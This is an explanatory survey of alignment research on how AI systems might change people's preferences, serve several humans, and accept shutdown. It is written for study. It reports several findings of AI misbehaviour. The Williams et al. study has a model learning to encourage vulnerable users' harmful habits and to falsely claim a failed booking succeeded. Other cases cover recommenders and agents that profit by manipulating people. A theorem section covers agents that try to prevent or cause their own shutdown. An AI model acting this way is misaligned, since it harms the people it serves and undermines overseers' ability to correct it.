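Demski and Garrabrant raise a problem beyond finding the boundary. In one example, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by searching for proofs about what would follow from each choice. If it takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because in logic a false premise implies anything. The agent can take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, even though the proof holds only because it takes the $5. They use Löb's theorem to show that this agent always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

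They don't expect advanced machines to make this mistake, but they argue that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent that can predict its own choice should evaluate the alternatives. Kenton's experimenters avoid the problem because they stand outside the system and change the ice themselves. Demski and Garrabrant remark that dividing a problem into an agent and the rest of the world is already most of the work of solving it.

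Some agents also gain from what others know about their decision rules. Suppose a baker's honesty about the weight of her loaves directly affects only her customers, who know what rule she follows and decide whether to buy from her on that basis. Her income then depends on her rule but not on her action. In a case with this structure, Kenton's algorithm labels the decision as a chance event. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use this kind of influence.

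An agent's prior can also exclude the true environment when that environment contains other agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI considers only environments that are computable in a certain weak sense, and AIXI itself is not. If the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's prior excludes it, so guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply. The paper develops a framework for multi-agent learning that accounts for embedded agents.

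None of the theorems on world models or agent discovery covers an agent that rewrites itself. The 2025 theorem assumes a fixed policy and fixed transition probabilities. Langlois and Everitt come closest. Their agent can damage its ability to act, but it cannot change its objective or learning rule.

The known-structure objection was therefore correct about the original formalisms, but researchers have since answered part of it. If they know the relevant variables and can intervene on the mechanisms, they can often work out which parts of a system are agents instead of assuming it. This may be enough for a recommender or a robot whose engineers understand its components, but it is not enough for a machine that can reason about its own code and change it, which is the kind that most worries the embedded-agency critics.

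## Machines that change what people want

A machine that learns people's preferences can also change them. CIRL rules this out by keeping those preferences, θ, fixed. But people pick up tastes and opinions from what they see and whom they talk to, so a machine that shows them things all day is bound to affect what they want. If its objective is to satisfy their preferences, it can do well by giving them what they want or by getting them to want something easier to give.

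IJCAI, AAAI and ICML, three of the main AI conferences, have all published research on machines that change what people want. Some of the researchers had already written the CIRL paper, so critics of assistance games can't say that the mainstream overlooked the problem.

### Steering what the machine learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that pursues its reward function while still learning what it is. In the running example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will score 10 points by aiming to be a banker but 1 by aiming to be a doctor, because banking is easier to achieve. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever goal the child adopts.

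| | Score by the banker's goal | Score by the doctor's goal | Score by the goal the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A child who maximises the last column asks the mother, even though asking the father is better under either goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can change the average reward function it ends up with. In an unriggable process, this average is the same whatever the agent does.

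An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. The chance that its goal is a win for white is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

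The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot alter:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. If the child's parents always agree, for instance, asking either one reveals which environment the child is in.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid, where a robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The robot could ask either parent which profession was the goal, but the mother's answer counted as correct. Each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot took the money without asking them. Because it was still undecided, it counted half the money's value and scored itself 4.9, but it earned −0.1 by the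 correct goal. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard.

The remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. If designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, it has a reason to write one itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the one someone would have put there if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing, because its own message is no evidence of what would have been there. On the grid, robots that learned this way earned 0.9 and 5.0 in the two cases above.

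This remedy conflicts with letting people correct the system. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. Carey and MIRI wanted safeguards in case designers made mistakes in that work.

Rohin Shah doubted that rigging was a danger in assistance games. He argued that a machine playing such a game optimally has no reason to rig its learning relative to the game's own prior. Armstrong agreed, provided the prior concerns things the machine can't influence, but he warned that a riggable process can appear to meet this condition. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to its programmer wanting cake and wanting death, and updates on what the programmer says. If death is easier to supply, the machine has a reason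 to pressure the programmer into asking for it.

Armstrong also described how a machine could gain reward by changing people without rigging anything. Suppose people refuse heroin if asked first, but want it once someone has forced it on them. A machine that assumes people know their own reward function has to find one that fits both facts, such as "no heroin if asked first, heroin if forced first". This θ never changes, so the machine follows the rules of CIRL, but it may find that forcing heroin on people earns the most reward.

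Banning all influence would also be wrong. Armstrong imagined someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would love them after a few tries. It seems fine for a machine to talk this person into trying a strawberry, but not into trying heroin. The machine also shouldn't stop people from ever acquiring new tastes. Shah agreed that assistance games do not come close to addressing how people learn new preferences, and said he had never claimed that writing down an assistance game makes a machine safe.

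### Removing the incentive

Designers who cannot say which changes in people are good can still try to stop a machine from profiting by any of them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. Their method removes the delicate part from the machine's calculations in three steps:

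1. Mark the delicate variables, Z, in a causal influence diagram.
2. Choose a default action and estimate how Z would develop after it.
3. Score each possible action by the reward it would earn if Z followed that default course, whatever the action would really do to Z.

The score therefore excludes any reward that an action earns through its effect on Z. The diagram no longer has a path from the decision through Z to the utility, so the machine has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

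In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can get past only by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this. Farquhar and colleagues mark the person's position as delicate and score each plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

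If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent will take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues often consider that desirable, because the agent adapts to events it did not plan. But an agent that gets no credit for changing the person's position also has no reason to pull the person out. That would be a serious defect in a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people.

The method requires designers to know which variables are delicate and how these would develop under the default. Experiments alone cannot identify the required effects when those effects extend over more than one step, so designers need further assumptions, which are easier to justify in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy if possible. Otherwise, designers can use a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or hold it at its current value.

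The choice of default can decide the outcome. With the invented click numbers for the recommender, if the default is measured posts, they score 30 for moderate users and inflammatory posts score 20, so the system shows those users measured posts. If the default is instead inflammatory posts for everyone, because the company already shows them, the calculation gives a moderate user an even chance of being angry tomorrow, whatever the system shows. Inflammatory posts then score 40 and measured ones 25, so the system shows inflammatory posts and makes people angry, even though it has no incentive to make them angry.

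Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics the system showed them, and those who clicked came back more often. The method slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and one that predicted users' tastes well caused more, because it kept showing them the same topics.

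This is why they required the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They hoped that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but they had no way to prove that any variable is stable. They also noted that several earlier proposals, including Armstrong's, rely on stability without stating it.

Another approach is to measure the changes in preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it is deployed. They compare the predicted change with a "safe" one, such as the change that would occur if users saw random items. The penalty is the difference between how much users value the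 chosen items with their new preferences and how much they would have valued the same items after the safe change. A recommender gets a large penalty if it leads people to love videos they would otherwise have found dull.

In simulations, the model predicted changes in preferences almost as well as if it had been given the true rules for how preferences develop. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. It scored 35% worse on the metric than a short-sighted recommender, which scored 40% worse than one trained to avoid the penalty. Unlike Farquhar's method, this method counts side effects as well as incentives. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers had to assume a rule linking preferences to choices, as in the work on learning values from behaviour. They also accept that the penalty will fall on some harmless or helpful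 changes, because no list of safe changes will be complete.

### Training on users' approval

Those simulations began with a rule for how preferences move. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked at what a language model learns when its reward is a thumbs up from the user. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version, had other language models play the users and rate the replies, and trained the model on the ratings. They used four settings:

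- In conversations like therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
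- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model found it only through random variation in its replies. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The rest seemed more independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while treating the rest properly. It could get approval from both groups because each user's background indicated which group they belonged to.

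This makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to spot.

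Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write backgrounds that made some of them seem vulnerable. The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable people, but not how many such people there are. In most of the settings, the model exploited wishes or blind spots that users already had. The smoking case comes closest to changing what people want, but Williams and colleagues call its rating rule unrealistic. Still, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model did not need a long-term plan to learn these behaviors.

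### Whose wishes count

A chatbot that encourages addiction is an easy case to judge. To find an objective that handles less obvious cases, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow θ to change during the interaction. In their model, the transition rule gives both the next state of the world and the person's next θ, which covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, which can evaluate any step, even one taken while the person had a different θ. They assume that the designer knows all the reward functions and how θ changes, so the difficulties that follow don't come from uncertainty about values.

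In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob values each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and a step without it at −100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system runs for ten steps and counts Bob's opinion at each step. Leaving him alone scores 10 × 10 = 100. Exposing him every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The system therefore does best by converting him, although he objected to it. Constant exposure would score −1,000 if the system counted only his original opinion, and 1,000 if it counted only his final one.

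Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind:

| Objective | What counts | What the system does to natural Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His opinion at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | His opinion at the end, applied to every step | Converts him | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | His opinion at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
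| Natural shifts reward | The opinions he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on those opinions |
| Constrained real-time reward | His opinion at each step, provided the system does not alter how his opinions develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | His present opinion of the next step | Leaves him alone | Makes the system less capable and still permits some manipulation |
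| Privileged reward | One opinion that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every opinion he could come to hold must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

A system that follows a person's initial wishes can change that person for the worse, even though the approach looks safe. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man called Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial wishes turns him into a poet and keeps him writing, although his new self rates every step at −10. The natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept longing to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone.

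Limiting how far ahead a system plans helps with some kinds of influence but not others. Over two steps, converting Bob yields a reward of −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone yields 20, so conversion is the better choice only when the system plans at least three steps ahead. But clickbait brings immediate reward, and users lose trust in the recommendations only later. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. MONA, a 2025 training method that rewards only an agent's current action and adds an overseer's approval, has the same difficulty. It would remove the incentive to convert Bob for later reward, but it would prevent clickbait only if the overseer disapproved of it.

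Carroll and colleagues' own objective, ParetoUD, allows a system to change people only if every self agrees the result is at least as good as inaction. Their example of a personal trainer shows how rarely that may happen. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is energetic and wants more of them. Her rewards and transitions are exactly the same as Bob's, so ParetoUD leaves her on the couch. Optimizing real-time reward gets her to exercise, but it also converts Bob.

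No rule that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently, though many people would want one to. A critic could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Diana on her couch may dislike nudges and still want to become someone who exercises, whereas Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues agree that it might help to let people evaluate the change itself, which their model does not directly allow. But this would not settle cases where the earlier and later selves also disagree about the change. They also doubt that designers could record everything relevant in a setting as open-ended as social media, where almost any content might influence someone's hobbies or politics.

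A defender of real-time reward could accept the result for Bob because, by the numbers, he is better off. This assumes that 100 points to Bob's converted self are worth as much as 100 points to his natural self, which philosophers and economists dispute. Letting the natural self object more strongly would not help, because the converted self could raise his own numbers in reply, and so on without end.

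Researchers did return to this hard case. Given a good enough causal model, designers can detect when an objective rewards changing people, and can often remove that reward. They still have to decide which changes are legitimate, whether by marking a variable as delicate, choosing a default or choosing whose opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no general formula will settle this, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another through such changes without one.

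## Assistance games with more than one human

In CIRL, the human has no reason to mislead the robot, because the robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences. If the robot serves two people with different preferences, each can gain by influencing what it believes about their own preferences. The robot then needs rules for weighing one person's wishes against the other's, and for deciding whose order to follow when one tells it to stop and the other tells it to carry on.

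Proponents call CIRL a base case, and some of them have worked on the harder game with several humans. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, defines a game in which one robot serves N people, each with a private reward function. The robot tries to maximise a social welfare function, which combines everyone's rewards into one number. This could be their sum, which the paper uses, or the reward of whoever is worst off. In the version the paper analyses, people first demonstrate what they like, and the robot then acts. Each person cares only about her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

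### Reasons to misreport

Suppose Alice likes the house at 22 degrees and Bob likes it at 18. Each shows the robot their preference by setting the thermostat, and the robot adopts the average. If both are honest, they get 20. But if Alice sets it to 26 and Bob is still honest, the average is 22, which is what she wants.

A common form of inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it looks for a reward function whose best behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly compute the exaggeration that benefits them most, so the difficulty of the calculation does not prevent manipulation. In an earlier grid-world test, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) found that a person did best by being honest when the two people's tastes overlapped, but not when they conflicted.

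Some rules give people no reason to exaggerate. If Carol moves in and likes 20 degrees, the robot can use the median of the three settings, and Alice gains nothing by choosing 26. This works because each person has one favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Economists also design payments that make lying unprofitable. Fickinger and colleagues use neither method, because preferences in real tasks do not always decline steadily from a single favourite, and their robot does not handle money.

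Without such restrictions, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A deterministic rule with three or more possible outcomes cannot give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless one person dictates the result. Allan Gibbard extended this in 1978 to rules that involve chance. A rule of this kind can give everyone such a strategy only if it is a lottery between rules with only two possible outcomes and rules that let one person choose.

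Suppose the robot makes one drink for the whole household, choosing whichever gets the most requests and breaking ties at random. Alice values cocoa at 0.5, tea at 0.4 and coffee at 0.1. Bob has asked for tea and Carol for coffee. If Alice asks for cocoa, the three drinks tie and she gets 0.33 on average. If she pretends to prefer tea, tea wins and she gets 0.4.

### Making lies costly

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from choices that people have to live with. They call a game "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own work. Each person then maximises

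β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her expected reward from the robot's behaviour)

where β is the weight she puts on the demonstration. If Alice has to make and drink whatever she votes for, and β is 1, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a vote for tea is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. With three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that lying can pay for a third of a voter's possible preferences when votes have no direct consequences. When β is 1, that falls to a ninth.

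They also offer a proof that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, a β above M removes the incentive to lie under any rule. This holds for a single choice, because a lie loses the person at least one point, multiplied by β, and cannot improve the robot's behaviour by more than M points. But they state the bound for demonstrations of any length, and it is too low for longer ones. Over T steps, a lie might still lose only one point, while the robot's behaviour could improve by up to T × M points, so β may have to be that high. In their grid world, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100.

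Such weights are plausible when people have worked for a long time beforehand and the robot will act only briefly, but much less plausible when a machine will be in charge for years. If Alice makes her own drinks for a week and the robot then makes them for ten years, β is about 0.002. The earlier paper acknowledges that the weight on demonstrations falls as the robot acts more often. The remedy is therefore weakest for long-running machines, which people have the most reason to manipulate.

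Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users trained in less than a day to make racist remarks. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. Those consequences would deter a sincere racist as much as a prankster, though, so people would be more polite but not necessarily more honest.

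### What honest choices leave out

Even when people act honestly, the robot may not learn enough about their preferences from their choices. Suppose Alice values coffee at 0.6 and cocoa at 0.4, Bob values tea at 0.6 and cocoa at 0.4, and neither wants the other's favourite. Cocoa is worth 0.8 in total, more than coffee or tea, but the robot sees Alice choose coffee and Bob choose tea, and never learns that both like cocoa. A robot that watches one perfectly rational human and then copies her favourite loses nothing afterwards, but with several humans it can keep losing reward for as long as it acts.

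Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out each person's choice only the first time she makes it. Once Alice gets her coffee, she has to choose something else, and so on until she has revealed her whole ranking, though not how much more she likes coffee than cocoa. With M options, the best possible total reward is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this robot achieves.

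The same difficulty arises with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit one reward function to everyone's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats this as a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often people prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. An assistance robot that fitted a single θ to everyone's pairwise choices in the same way would also be using the Borda rule, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

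Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If Alice and Bob each value coffee 1 more than tea, and Carol values tea 5 more than coffee, tea has the higher total value. But they vote exactly as they would if Carol only slightly preferred tea. Halpern and colleagues report that this ambiguity remains under almost any rule linking preference strength to choice probability, including the Boltzmann model. Two comparisons per person instead of one can reveal much more about the population, under certain assumptions about its structure.

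A robot that knew everyone's rewards exactly would still need a welfare function to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding the rewards ranks the two equally, but multiplying them favours the first. Designers cannot learn which function is right by watching people, so they have to supply it, much like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

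They also describe a failure that resembles Milli and colleagues' missing features. If the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted function can rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the other. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent papers on getting people to report their preferences truthfully during training, so strategic behaviour is now a research topic for language models too.

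### People who expect different things

Alice and Bob may also disagree about facts. In January 2017, MIRI announced a result by its researcher Andrew Critch about machines that serve people with different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed it further. Both papers study Pareto-optimal policies, which nobody can improve for one principal without making them worse for another. If the principals share beliefs, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that the machine should maximise a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell prove that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ.

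In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They have to agree on the robot's policy before they see the cake. Halving the cake is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

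The robot carries out this bet by multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observes. Suppose the weights start equal and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1, which gives 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling.

| What the robot does | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Weighted sum with equal weights | Weighted sum after seeing red |
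|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Halves it | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

With fixed weights, the robot would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were at least 2/3, and likewise for Bob. The weights cannot both be that high, so no fixed weights produce the bet. The disagreement also has to be large enough for the bet to be worthwhile. If each were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and they would do better to halve the cake.

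The update looks like Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each person's wishes matter as well as whose predictions the robot trusts. Desai and colleagues tested this on a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first principal believed that the robot's moves always worked, and the second believed that they failed a fifth of the time. The robot started towards the second principal's goal. After eight moves had worked in a row, the second principal's weight relative to the first had fallen to about a sixth of its original value, and the robot turned towards the other goal. When moves could fail, the first failure permanently reduced the first principal's weight to zero, because that principal had considered failure impossible.

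One reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, admired the idea but objected to its "pretty heavy assumptions". People often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one, and may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

### Whose shutdown order counts

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather cancel the bet. Suppose either he or Alice can switch the robot off, and that they will then halve the cake themselves. Bob would switch it off if the cake were red, and Alice would if it were green. Both can foresee this, so the agreement is worth only 20 to each of them instead of 27. It is worth 27 only if the robot ignores a shutdown order from a rational person who understands exactly what it is doing. Desai and colleagues recognise that losing principals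 may be tempted to end the cooperation, and they measured how sharply those principals' expectations fell during the grid experiments. Critch and Russell did not analyse principals who keep some control over the machine, leaving that case to future work.

Adding machines to the game weakens the deference result less than adding people does. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to several agents that can act or ask one human for guidance. In one version, a defending agent protects a computer network against an adversary. If the human is rational and on the defender's side, the defender has an incentive to ask whenever it is unsure which action is better, even with many adversaries and actions. If the human answers at random, the defender never does better by asking, as in the original game.

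The result becomes less predictable when two agents can both ask and may have conflicting interests. Dable-Heath and colleagues consider agents that don't know whether each has a best action regardless of what the other does, or whether they are playing something like rock-paper-scissors. Under some beliefs about which game they are playing, an agent becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. Both agents still defer under some conditions, but designers can no longer assume that a more rational human will make them more willing to ask.

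With several humans, the deference theorem can fail even if everyone is rational and honest. Suppose a robot that maximizes the total value to Alice and Bob is considering repainting the kitchen. Repainting is worth 6 to Bob and, with equal probability, 4 or −4 to Alice. Only Alice knows which, and only she can switch the robot off. The total is either 10 or 2, so repainting without asking is worth 6 on average. If the robot asks, Alice stops it half the time, and the average falls to 5. She stops it when she dislikes the plan, even though repainting would still add 2 to the total. If repainting were worth only 2 to Bob, the total would be 6 or −2. Asking would then be worth 3 on average and acting without asking 2, so the robot would ask.

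The theorem does hold if Alice and Bob use the switch only when the plan's total value is negative, because they then act as a single rational human. But they would have to tell each other honestly how much they care, and each would again have an incentive to exaggerate. The base-case defence is therefore reasonable for extra machines under one well-informed supervisor but weaker for extra people, because the original proof relies on the human and the robot sharing one objective.

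A majority vote would not always produce a clear order either. Suppose the robot could paint the kitchen blue, paint it green or switch itself off, and the three housemates rank these options as follows:

- Alice: blue, green, off.
- Bob: green, off, blue.
- Carol: off, blue, green.

If the robot proposes blue, Bob and Carol outvote Alice and switch it off. If it proposes green, Alice and Bob let it go ahead, although Alice and Carol would both have preferred blue. The robot's choice of colour therefore determines whether the majority switches it off. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for handling such cycles, called maximal lotteries, which chooses at random among the tied options. Here it would switch the robot off a third of the time.

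## Shutdown results that do not rely on learning values

In an assistance game, a robot lets people switch it off because they may know something it does not. Designers could instead make accepting shutdown part of the robot's goal, whatever it believes about human values. Utility indifference, an early attempt at this, failed in Carey's games because the robot could still gain from a detour past the button. Newer designs also don't rely on uncertainty about values, but each requires its designers to supply something else.

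### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a causal influence diagram to work out when an off switch actually protects people. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It first shapes the conversation, which affects whether the user asks it to stop. It then either stops or carries on, for instance by opening a new chat window. They call its policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

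- **Obedience:** if the user asks for shutdown, the chatbot and any systems it has created shut down, even in situations where she would not normally ask.
- **Vigilance:** the user asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to be better off with the system off.
- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected value of at least zero for her.

Without the last condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that even an attentive user would never dare to switch it off.

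If a policy meets all three conditions, the user's expected utility is at least zero. Vigilance and obedience ensure that the system stops whenever stopping is better for her, so she does at least as well as if it always shut down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down would give her an expected utility of at least zero.

A system can also stop at the right times without obeying. One version of the chatbot manipulates users' requests, works out what they want from the result, and then does the opposite of what they ask. This serves users well until one of them comes to care only about being obeyed. For her, the chatbot is worth −1 and shutting down is worth 0. Carey and Everitt prove that being obedient and ensuring the user's vigilance are together necessary and sufficient for a system to remain at least as good as shutdown under every change in her values that leaves her vigilant.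 This is a reason to want obedience even from a system that already knows what people want.

Vigilance and caution both depend on the user's true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to the three conditions, but acknowledge that designers who knew the user's utility function could simply have the machine maximise it. The conditions also permit some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good for them. The conditions are more useful as a standard for judging other designs. Utility indifference, a causal variant of it and CIRL all meet this standard only under strong assumptions.

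### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is difficult. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent can influence whether the button is pressed, has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better results, and does not care about tampering in itself. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one.

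Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It can rank two futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but has no preference between futures of different lengths. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option would make an indifferent agent prefer it. A person choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and still have none if the law firm offers slightly more money.

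Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* describes such an agent as choosing as if it could not affect how long it will run, and warns that this can seriously harm its performance. Suppose a warehouse robot treats shutdown at noon and shutdown in the evening as equally likely, whatever it does. One plan would ship 100 parcels by evening but none by noon, and another would ship 60 by noon and none after. The robot values the first plan at 50 parcels and the second at 60, so it chooses the second. But if the supervisor would almost certainly let the first plan run until evening, that plan would ship nearly 100 parcels on average.

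Thorstad also argues that such designs impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and questions whether the theorem makes them necessary. An agent could prefer to carry on but prefer to stop once someone asks, just as a dog may drop something it wants to eat when told to. That would satisfy Thornley's first requirement but not necessarily the second, since the agent might learn to avoid being asked, as a dog may learn to eat things where it can't hear the command.

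Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in grid worlds, and reduced the reward when an agent kept choosing the same episode length. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random while collecting coins effectively at each length. Training can therefore produce the intended pattern of choices in simple agents, but the experiments did not test whether a capable agent with this pattern would interfere with its off switch.

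### Putting deference first

Another option is to rank deference above the task. In a strict, or lexicographic, ordering, a machine compares its options on the most important component first, and uses the next component only to break ties. Suppose Alice tells Rob to stop:

| Rob's option | Deference | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and lose the booking details | 1 | 2 |
| Stop and keep the booking details | 1 | 5 |
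| Ignore her | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Rob rules out ignoring her because 0 is less than 1, and then keeps the booking details because 5 is more than 2. Rob would make the same choices if the million were a billion.

A finite bonus for obeying would be less reliable. A bonus of 100 outweighs three further tasks worth 30 each, but not four. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon point out that the bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would not help either. Infinity plus 2 equals infinity plus 5, so Rob could not choose between the two ways of stopping.

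Strict ordering causes trouble when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a top-ranked rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, since any drive could kill someone. They think a shutdown command is easier to handle because it is clear and people can prepare for it, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. But a machine that ranked deference strictly first would still give up its whole task for a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of missing a shutdown command.

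Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an assistant five objectives, in descending order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task. In each round of the off-switch game, the assistant scores 1 on deference if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.

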